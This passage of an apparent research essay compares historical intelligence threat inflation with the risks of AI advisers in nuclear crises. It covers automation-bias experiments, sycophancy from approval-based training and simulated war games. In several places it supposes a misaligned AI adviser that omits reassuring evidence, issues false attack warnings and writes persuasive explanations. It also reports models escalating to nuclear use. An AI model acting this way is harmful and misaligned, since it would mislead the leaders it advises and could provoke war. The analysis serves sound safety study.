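Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the joint estimates, admitted in a briefing note of February 1961 that the evidence on Soviet deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". Analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but they thought the threat was too important to leave them out, and defence planners needed figures.

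The agencies shared their evidence with one another, so they disagreed mostly about how to interpret it. Bird and Bird point out that each service expected the estimates to affect its share of the defence budget, and the highest figures came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit. Its officers may still have believed their figures. Foreign deception also played some part, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing about how many missiles he had, but every service heard the same boasts.

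When analysts could not photograph most of the places where Soviet missiles might have been, they reasoned, fairly, that finding none did not mean there were none. By September 1961 satellites had covered much of the Soviet Union, and the other agencies cut their estimates sharply. A note to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* records that the Air Force's intelligence chief still estimated about 50 launchers.

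Politicians made the missile gap look worse by comparing the missiles the Soviet Union could build with those the United States planned to build. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Pentagon began giving Congress figures for what the Soviet Union would probably build only in January 1960. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that year, although the CIA's director had briefed him on Soviet missiles in July. Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while the evidence was still uncertain.

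The exaggeration strengthened the case for building more American missiles and made an American first strike look riskier. When the real figure emerged, a first strike looked easier. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen circulated a study of a surprise attack on the small Soviet long-range force, but Kennedy never ordered such an attack.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

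The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) leaves no doubt that North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox on 2 August 1964. Two nights later the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and on 7 August Congress gave him broad authority to use force in the region.

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, concluded that the second attack never happened. His study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, appeared in the agency's classified journal in 2001. He found that NSA staff had left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their summary reports. The omitted intercepts showed North Vietnamese crews salvaging boats damaged on 2 August. Staff had also combined two unrelated messages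 into one translation, which became the administration's main evidence of an attack.

Selection on that scale can reverse a conclusion even if no report is forged. Suppose an analyst starts out 50% sure of an attack and 100 intercepts exist. Ten are evidence for an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, and 90 are slight evidence against it, with a ratio of 0.9 each. If the intercepts are independent, an analyst who sees only the ten ends up 98% sure of an attack, while one who sees all 100 ends up less than 1% sure.

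Hanyok did not find that the White House had ordered any of this. History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* reproduces a press account that gives the motive as covering up earlier mistakes. Ray Cline, then head of analysis at the CIA, later recalled that officials knew Johnson disliked uncertainty. The two motives are compatible, since staff will find it harder to admit a mistake to a president who wants a clear answer.

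In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, said Hanyok had made the case against the second attack more convincing, but he disputed parts of Hanyok's account of the reporting. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Some witnesses never accepted that no enemy boats were there. Proceedings (2010), a naval magazine, carried the testimony of two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water. But the destroyers were firing at radar contacts that night, so the flashes alone don't show that anyone fired back.

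### Team B, 1976

Critics thought the CIA underestimated the Soviet Union, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed letting outsiders assess the same data. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused in 1975. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, when President Gerald Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) recounts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, which became known as Team B. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did, so they did not need to pressure anyone to change a conclusion.

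Team B argued that Soviet leaders rejected mutual deterrence and wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Team B's own reasoning could be very hard to disprove. For example, when it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new kind of submarine detector, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

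*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) compares American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy with the papers of a Soviet defence official. After Team B's review, American analysts generally assumed that half the warheads from the new Soviet missiles would land within about 400 metres of their targets. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres. For the improved models of the late 1970s, American analysts estimated 220 to 280 metres, and Soviet planners 350 to 400. Team B was only partly responsible for these errors, because the intelligence agencies themselves misjudged the improved missiles after new flight tests began in 1977.

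Errors of that size matter because missile silos are small targets. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within R metres, and the accuracy is C metres, then under a standard approximation

chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

If a warhead has an illustrative lethal radius of 300 metres and an accuracy of 250 metres, it has a 63% chance of destroying a silo, and two warheads have an 86% chance. At an accuracy of 400 metres, those chances fall to 32% and 54%, and the share of silos that survive two warheads rises from 14% to 46%. Analysts who wrongly assumed 250 metres would tell a president that his land-based missiles were nearly defenceless, and few people outside a technical committee could object. In Podvig's reconstruction, the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

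Team B still has defenders. *From the Archives* (2025), published by the US defence think tank NIPP, credits it with exposing mirror-imaging (assuming that an adversary thinks as you do) and other bad habits. The warning about mirror-imaging was sound, and American analysts arguably made that mistake in 1984 when they dismissed Soviet fears of an attack. But Team B's members instead assumed a hostile Soviet Union, and the evidence from Soviet archives fits that assumption poorly.

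### Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies finished a national estimate of Iraq's weapons after less than three weeks' work, because senators wanted it before voting on war. After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of investigators, searched the country.

| Judgement in the estimate | Main evidence | What the searchers concluded |
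|---|---|---|
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them | A defector code-named Curveball | No such weapons or plants |
| Iraq had probably stocked 100–500 tonnes of chemical agents | Suspicious truck movements and gaps in Iraq's old accounts | No stockpile, only scattered old munitions |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Purchases of aluminium tubes and other equipment | The programme ended in 1991 |

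Curveball was an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him but would not give the Americans direct access, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on what he told the Germans. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up. A man who wanted Saddam Hussein gone had deceived the agencies about biological weapons. Several officials had doubted him before the war, but they did not stop others from using his claims.

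Experts also dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme. The Energy Department thought that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, though it agreed that the programme was restarting. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case for a restart compelling. The CIA's public version of the estimate did not identify either department as a dissenter and left out many phrases such as "we judge". It also omitted the admission that the agencies had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

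Three official inquiries looked for political pressure on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence in 2004 that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements. The Robb-Silberman commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, agreed in 2005. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but it criticised the government's public dossier for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

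In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner disagreed with the inquiries. He argued that leaders politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and face serious opposition at home, because they need the agencies' authority to win the argument. Iraq fits this account well. Vice President Dick Cheney declared in August 2002, before the estimate existed, that there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons, so any analyst who expressed doubt afterwards was contradicting him.

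The inquiries mostly asked whether anyone had made analysts change their conclusions, and an analyst who anticipates what policymakers want can truthfully answer no. Paul Pillar, who coordinated intelligence on the Middle East at the time, later compared the effect to a steady wind that people lean with unconsciously. The Robb-Silberman commission itself described a climate that discouraged scepticism, and it had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. But pressure can't be the whole explanation, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had such weapons, as Jervis pointed out in his study of the failure.

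The commissioners' criticism of the president's daily briefings bears most directly on an AI adviser. They found the briefings more alarmist than the October estimate, with striking headlines and repeated items that made a few sources look like many. Staff seem to have done this unintentionally, because they had to hold a busy reader's attention every morning. An AI trained to write summaries that leaders find useful could pick up the same habit.

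In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked why open debate failed to correct the Bush administration's exaggerated claims about the threat from Iraq. He argued that the administration controlled the secret intelligence and could choose what to release, and that the public tends to defer to a president on foreign policy. The attacks of September 2001 had also made Americans more willing to believe the worst. Journalists, independent experts and the opposition party did too little to challenge the claims, although Kaufmann thought that evidence already available was enough to refute many of them. In a nuclear crisis, outside critics might not learn what the leader had read until it was over.

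### The disputes over Iran, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June President Donald Trump said that she was wrong, and American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months, but Trump insisted that they had "obliterated" it. The defense secretary dismissed the agency's head that August. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, other analysts could take it as a warning against contradicting the president.

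The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to El Español's *Gabbard, la jefa de Inteligencia que contradice a Trump* (2026), the White House described an "imminent nuclear threat" the next day. But the written testimony that US intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard gave the Senate in March included a finding that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants since the 2025 strikes. According to Asianet Newsable's *Iran Was NOT Rebuilding Nukes!*, she left the finding out of her spoken statement and told a senator that she had run out of time, but she did not dispute it.

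When asked whether the intelligence agencies had judged Iran's nuclear threat imminent, Gabbard replied that only the president could decide that, according to WHEE's *Gabbard questioned on whether Iran posed 'imminent nuclear threat'*. On that view, the agencies would give the president no independent estimate of how likely an attack was, which a decision about preemption depends on.

Other officials defended the claim. CIA director John Ratcliffe called Iran an immediate threat. Fox News' *Gabbard sidesteps Iran 'imminent threat' claim under Senate grilling* notes that in mid-2025 Iran held about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. In Newsmax's *CIA's Ratcliffe* (2026), officials explained that "imminent" referred to Iran's capability and readiness rather than a particular event. That reasoning supports a preventive attack but describes it as preemptive. Joe Kent,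 the government's top counterterrorism official, resigned over the war and denied that any threat was imminent.

Before the war, Gabbard also gave Trump an assessment that killing Iran's supreme leader could bring a more extreme government to power, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026). He went ahead with the attack despite the warning.

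Arab News' *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (2026) reports that Israeli officials sometimes told senior White House staff directly about alleged plots to kill the president. These warnings did not go through American analysts first, and American intelligence could not independently confirm them, though they may still have been true. An AI assistant used by an official could also pass on warnings that analysts had not reviewed.

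### How long the arguments took, and whom the United States fought

The argument over the missile gap lasted four years, and the argument over Soviet intentions lasted longer. Cheney gave his speech nearly seven months before the invasion of Iraq. In each case critics had time to speak, and during the missile gap debate the government also had time to build a satellite that settled the question.

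The United States went to war with North Vietnam, Iraq and Iran, none of which could destroy it. When officials exaggerated the strength of the Soviet Union, which could have killed millions of Americans, presidents bought more weapons and did not attack. No inflated threat led to nuclear use in these cases. The comparison is limited because the exaggerations about the Soviet Union mostly concerned its forces and long-term aims, not an attack expected within days.

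In these cases, leaders also mostly influenced the intelligence, whereas in the AI scenario manipulated intelligence would influence leaders. Bush and Trump were already inclined to use force, and intelligence served partly to persuade other people.

Of these cases, Johnson's 1964 decision to bomb North Vietnam came closest to the speed of a nuclear crisis. Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, cabled within hours that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. His doubts reached Washington before the aircraft took off. Officials asked for confirmation, took intercepted North Vietnamese messages as proof of the attack, and let the strikes go ahead.

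## Whether officials defer to AI advice

In August 1964 American officials believed a false report of an attack because it came from analysts they trusted. A false warning from an AI could reach a leader in much the same way if the officials who saw it first believed it. People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine has the better record. In a study of forecasting, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people drop an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

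Aversion to AI advice would make it harder for a misaligned AI to frighten officials, but it could also lead them to ignore an honest AI that had correctly called a warning false.

### How researchers measure deference

The usual experiment has three steps:

1. The participant answers a question that has a right answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile.
2. An adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, recommends an answer. The researchers make this advice right or wrong at random.
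3. The participant keeps the first answer or changes it.

People show automation bias when they change a right answer after wrong advice, and aversion when they keep a wrong answer after right advice. The measure of aversion is cruder, because people may keep an answer out of self-confidence without distrusting the machine.

The experiment can't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A manipulative adviser might rely on those errors most. It could leave out reassuring intercepts, as NSA staff did in 1964, and expect nobody to ask for them. Participants also commit to an answer before they see the advice. A president usually hears an estimate before forming his own, so such results may understate how much the estimate would sway him.

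### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study in a national security setting. Its participants were about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative, except that the Russian and Chinese ones covered only city dwellers. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In some rounds they had no adviser, and in the others the adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

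Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after getting advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with no background, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

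The fall in deference at high scores is less certain than the rise at low scores. The 16% seems to be the curve's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score in the sample, the curve gives about 19%, so the most experienced people deferred about as much as the least experienced. It's also unclear where the fall begins. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, which more than three-quarters of the participants scored below, but the raw averages peak near the mean score of 0.22.

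The switching rate also measures reliance on advice, whether or not the advice is good. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing should take advice. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. Officials judging whether an enemy is about to launch nuclear weapons may be closer to the second group, since nobody has had practice at it.

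### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
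| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted share of rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI, and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain this, but they didn't test that explanation. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

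Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That comparison is doubtful because the civilian count seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant, and anyone who kept a right answer in those rounds would appear to be rejecting correct advice. They describe the rounds as ones where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and count 1,592 of them for civilians. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, makes only about 1,560 rounds, including those where the AI agreed.

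The cadets cared more about how well tested the adviser was than about whether it was a machine. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, but the rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same (6.5% and 6.1%). This is sensible, but it would help a misaligned AI with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An AI that was honest about everything except an enemy's intentions would look consistently accurate.

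### Stakes, seniority, time pressure and explanations

Experiments on serving soldiers point more towards distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but gives no effect sizes. In the Australian Army Research Centre's simulations of decisions about lethal force, participants did not necessarily give any weight to the AI's data.

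If people distrust AI more when more lives are at stake, leaders would probably be especially wary of an AI that recommended a nuclear strike. They might be less willing to dismiss its warning of an attack, because doing so can feel reckless, whereas rejecting a recommendation to strike is the cautious choice. An AI adviser trying to start a war would therefore only need to warn of an attack and let people draw their own conclusions.

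There is little evidence on how seniority affects trust in AI. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Each officer rated nine randomly varied descriptions of a military AI. The ratings were converted to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Rank made only a limited difference. Trust averaged 0.68 for AI that collects intelligence, 0.07 higher than for AI that carries out strikes. It averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems. So these officers had relatively high trust in AI for intelligence work, where a manipulative adviser would do the most harm.

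Lushenko asked officers about their trust in AI but did not test whether they would follow its advice. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An officer could mean this and still approve an AI-drafted summary late at night with more left to read.

In the nine-country data, the harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. Those rounds combined less time with better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. A three-second difference in a survey is also weak evidence of how a president with ten minutes to decide would respond to AI advice.

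Honest explanations seem to help people use AI well. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and led soldiers to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. The National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations were more explainable, although self-rated experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-rated non-experts accepted more recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time, but those recommendations were about interface settings, so very little was at stake.

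A misaligned AI would write its own explanations and, unlike the advisers in the aircraft experiments, could answer objections. Explanations that make an honest system easier to trust would do the same for a dishonest one, unless readers could check them against the original reports.

Knowing that AI is involved can affect a crisis decision even when the AI gives no advice. In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied how national security practitioners see the judgements and actions of algorithms. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the survey experiments, AI use by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected American practitioners' decisions in crises between states. None of these experiments tested legislators or diplomats receiving AI advice.

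### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects and which can fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March the computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

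Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and units habitually left the system on its automatic settings. That habit was a matter of policy as much as psychology, and an experiment on individuals would not detect it. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli AI system that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the decisive factor was how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. An organisation can therefore defer to a machine even if none of its members is especially trusting.

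Rejecting correct advice from a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

The crews in 1988 and 2003 were both expecting to be attacked. The 1988 crew rejected correct, reassuring information from a machine, and the 2003 crew accepted a machine's false alarm. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, frightened people will trust an alarmist AI more than a reassuring one.

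### Why a president is not a Patriot crew

The Patriot crew had a single object on a display, about a minute to decide, and a drill for defending themselves. A president in a slow crisis has days, can ask questions, and hears from people who disagree. These differences should make a president harder to mislead than the crew, except after a warning of missiles in flight, when the two situations are much more alike.

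In other ways a president is in a worse position. Another radar or a radio call could have shown that the Tornado was friendly, but no single check can settle what an enemy leader intends. No one can learn from experience how far to trust a forecast of nuclear attack either, because no nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that users tend to overrate a new technology at first and underrate it later, and that there is still too little evidence to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability. In an expert exercise that did not measure anyone's behaviour, the Carnegie Endowment considered an AI adviser with a seat at a National Security Council meeting and expected it to affect the speed of decisions, officials' perceptions and groupthink.

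No study has tested whether heads of government defer to AI advice under real nuclear danger, and it is hard to see how one could. The 8% and 18% from the aircraft experiment are therefore poor estimates of how likely officials are to trust misleading AI advice in a nuclear crisis. The experiment does show that people sometimes follow wrong advice they could have checked, and that some groups do so less than others.

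A president may also not realize that an estimate came from an AI. It could arrive as the view of staff who had already accepted it, as happened in Hawaii when an analyst put a chatbot's finding into a standard intelligence report. Suppose three officials handle a false estimate in turn, and each has an 18% chance of accepting it. If they check it independently, it gets past all three about 0.6% of the time. But if the first official rewrites it as ordinary staff work, the other two might each accept it 80% of the time because it seems to come from a colleague. It would then get past all three about 12% of the time, so two or three out of 20 such estimates would reach the president.

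In some places, fewer people are available to check AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in one US Army corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

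## Whether AI advisers echo and amplify a leader's fears

An AI adviser could make a frightened leader more frightened just by agreeing with him. AI systems' tendency to tell users what fits their stated views or wishes is called sycophancy. It could have this effect even if the AI has no plan to start a war and nobody has tampered with it, because the usual way of training chatbots pushes them towards agreement.

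### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer.
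3. They adjust the first model so that its replies score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

If people like a reply slightly better when it agrees with them, the reward model will score agreement slightly higher, and step 3 can turn that into a strong habit. Suppose raters compare two equally good replies and pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time, odds of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. In the standard mathematical description of step 3, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by 1.22 raised to a power that grows as the penalty weakens. If the power is 10, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. Real training may not go this far, since raters often mark down agreement that is plainly wrong.

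People seem to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people rated replies that took the user's side about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its models by user satisfaction would count sycophancy as an improvement.

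In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release, after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. So developers can notice and remove extreme sycophancy, but a milder slant that appeared mostly in answers about a foreign government would draw far fewer complaints.

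### How often models agree, and what it does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three kinds of text. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The 47% could be a relative increase, which would put the models at about 57%, or a gap in percentage points, which would put them at 86%. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, readers had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models told 51% of the posters that they were not. On 6,560 statements describing harmful or deceitful actions, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

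These rates leave out replies that took no clear position. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed the harmful action in roughly one in ten of all its replies. The human baseline also came from people who wrote popular Reddit answers and from professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people's friends.

The best evidence of how sycophantic AI affects users is a live experiment with 800 people. Each discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Effects were larger in an experiment with invented quarrels. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a version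 of this work in *Science* that covers three experiments with 2,405 participants, and they found effects after a single conversation.

The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In the spiral model, a government similarly fails to notice how threatening its own forces look to its rival. A leader who described a rival's mobilisation to such an adviser might hear little about the rival's own fears.

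Some of the measured gap between a sycophantic AI and a comparison AI may come from the comparison AI making people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user.

The main evidence against amplification is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In that experiment, 1,500 people faced decision problems from 30 areas of economics and related fields, said which way they were leaning, talked to an AI and then made a final choice. The AI's advice favoured whatever people were leaning towards, yet on average their choices became less polarised. Polarisation fell by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 30 areas. It rose significantly in only one, which is about what chance alone would produce.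 One possible reason is that even slanted advice contains arguments the user hadn't thought of.

Judging whether an enemy means to attack is more like judging a quarrel than solving a textbook decision problem, because the other party is absent and the user cannot check the answer. But the participants in the quarrel studies were ordinary people recalling fairly minor conflicts, and they had no intelligence staff, so the size of the effect on a government is unknown.

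### What an agreeable adviser's warning is worth

Suppose an official who fears an attack asks an AI whether one is likely. An honest AI would say yes 80% of the time if an attack were coming and 20% of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 4. A sycophantic AI notices the official's fear and says yes 95% or 80% of the time, a ratio of only 1.19. If the official starts at 40%:

- a yes from the honest AI should raise the estimate to 73%
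- a yes from the sycophantic AI should raise it to 44%

An official who mistook the sycophantic AI for an honest one would raise their probability estimate to 73% after a yes, above the critical probability of 60%, on almost no evidence. But a no from the sycophantic AI would be as informative as a no from the honest one, since both have a likelihood ratio of 0.25.

The AI may never hear from the leader. More often, staff would ask it a question based on the assumption that the enemy is preparing to attack, such as how to respond to those preparations. Answering without questioning that assumption is one form of sycophancy, but Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit endorsement.

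A sycophantic AI adviser would also reassure a calm leader, even one who was wrong to be calm. It would have told Stalin in the spring of 1941 that Germany was bluffing.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

An adviser that tended to favour escalation could be dangerous even if it never flattered anyone. Researchers have mostly studied this tendency by having models play national leaders in simulated crises, as Payne (2026) did in *AI Arms and Influence* with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

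In his game, two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals compete for territory, moving simultaneously. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaces a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

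Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Payne gave each action a number that the models didn't see. The table shows in how many of its 14 games each model reached a given level.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
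|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Accounts of the study disagree on how often its games reached tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that 95% did, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. Payne's paper reports that both sides signalled in 95% of the games (20 of 21) and that at least one side reached the level for tactical use in 95%. The paper's closest figure to 75% is 76%, for threats against cities.

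The 95% figure for tactical use is somewhat too high because it counts every level from 450 up, including two that are only threats. Payne reports three occasions when a model threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so at most three games involved threats alone. A model therefore used a nuclear weapon in 17 to 20 of the 21 games, perhaps sometimes by accident.

Nuclear use also looks more routine when counted by game than by move. Payne lists 28 moves at level 450 or above that came before a game's final turn. Even if every final-turn move was also at that level, the total would be 70 of about 650 moves, so between 4% and 11% of moves were at level 450 or above.

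The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear use, but in Payne's paper that figure covers all nuclear-level moves, including signals. For moves at level 450 or above, Payne gives a de-escalation rate of 18% in one place and 14% in another.

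GPT-5.2 reached the level for tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. All-out war happened three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice raised GPT-5.2 to that level from a lower one. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, two of which described the models' state or government as facing destruction, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

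The rules also reward escalation. A side gains territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and enough territory wins the game, however many people would have died. A human player who cared only about winning might also have used nuclear weapons often, but Payne had no human players to compare the models with.

### What the models made of a reported threat

One of Payne's scenarios comes close to this danger. Payne told each model that intelligence agencies were highly confident the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In one game, Gemini ordered an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another, Claude noticed that its general briefing mentioned "significant gaps" in intelligence on the opponent, decided that the warning might be wrong, and opened with the most peaceful move short of a concession.

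If the threat had been a false alarm, one model would have attacked and another would have questioned the evidence. But the scenario presented the threat as fact, whereas an adviser would have to judge whether such a report was true.

The models' predictions of their opponents' moves measure threat perception more directly. In this game, only Gemini exaggerated its opponents' aggression on average. It overestimated their next action by 55 points on Payne's scale, which goes up to 1000, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43 and Claude was almost exactly right.

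Accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games. None of the three models told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and Payne found that models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Analysts who made the same mistake would tell a leader that the enemy had chosen to escalate.

### Asking models for recommendations

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, has models recommend an action to a state instead of playing its leader. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, had experts write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They gave each scenario to eight models, varied which country was being advised, and asked every question five times.

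In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended use. The combined rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. In Payne's games, at least 41% of moves were nuclear signals or something more extreme.

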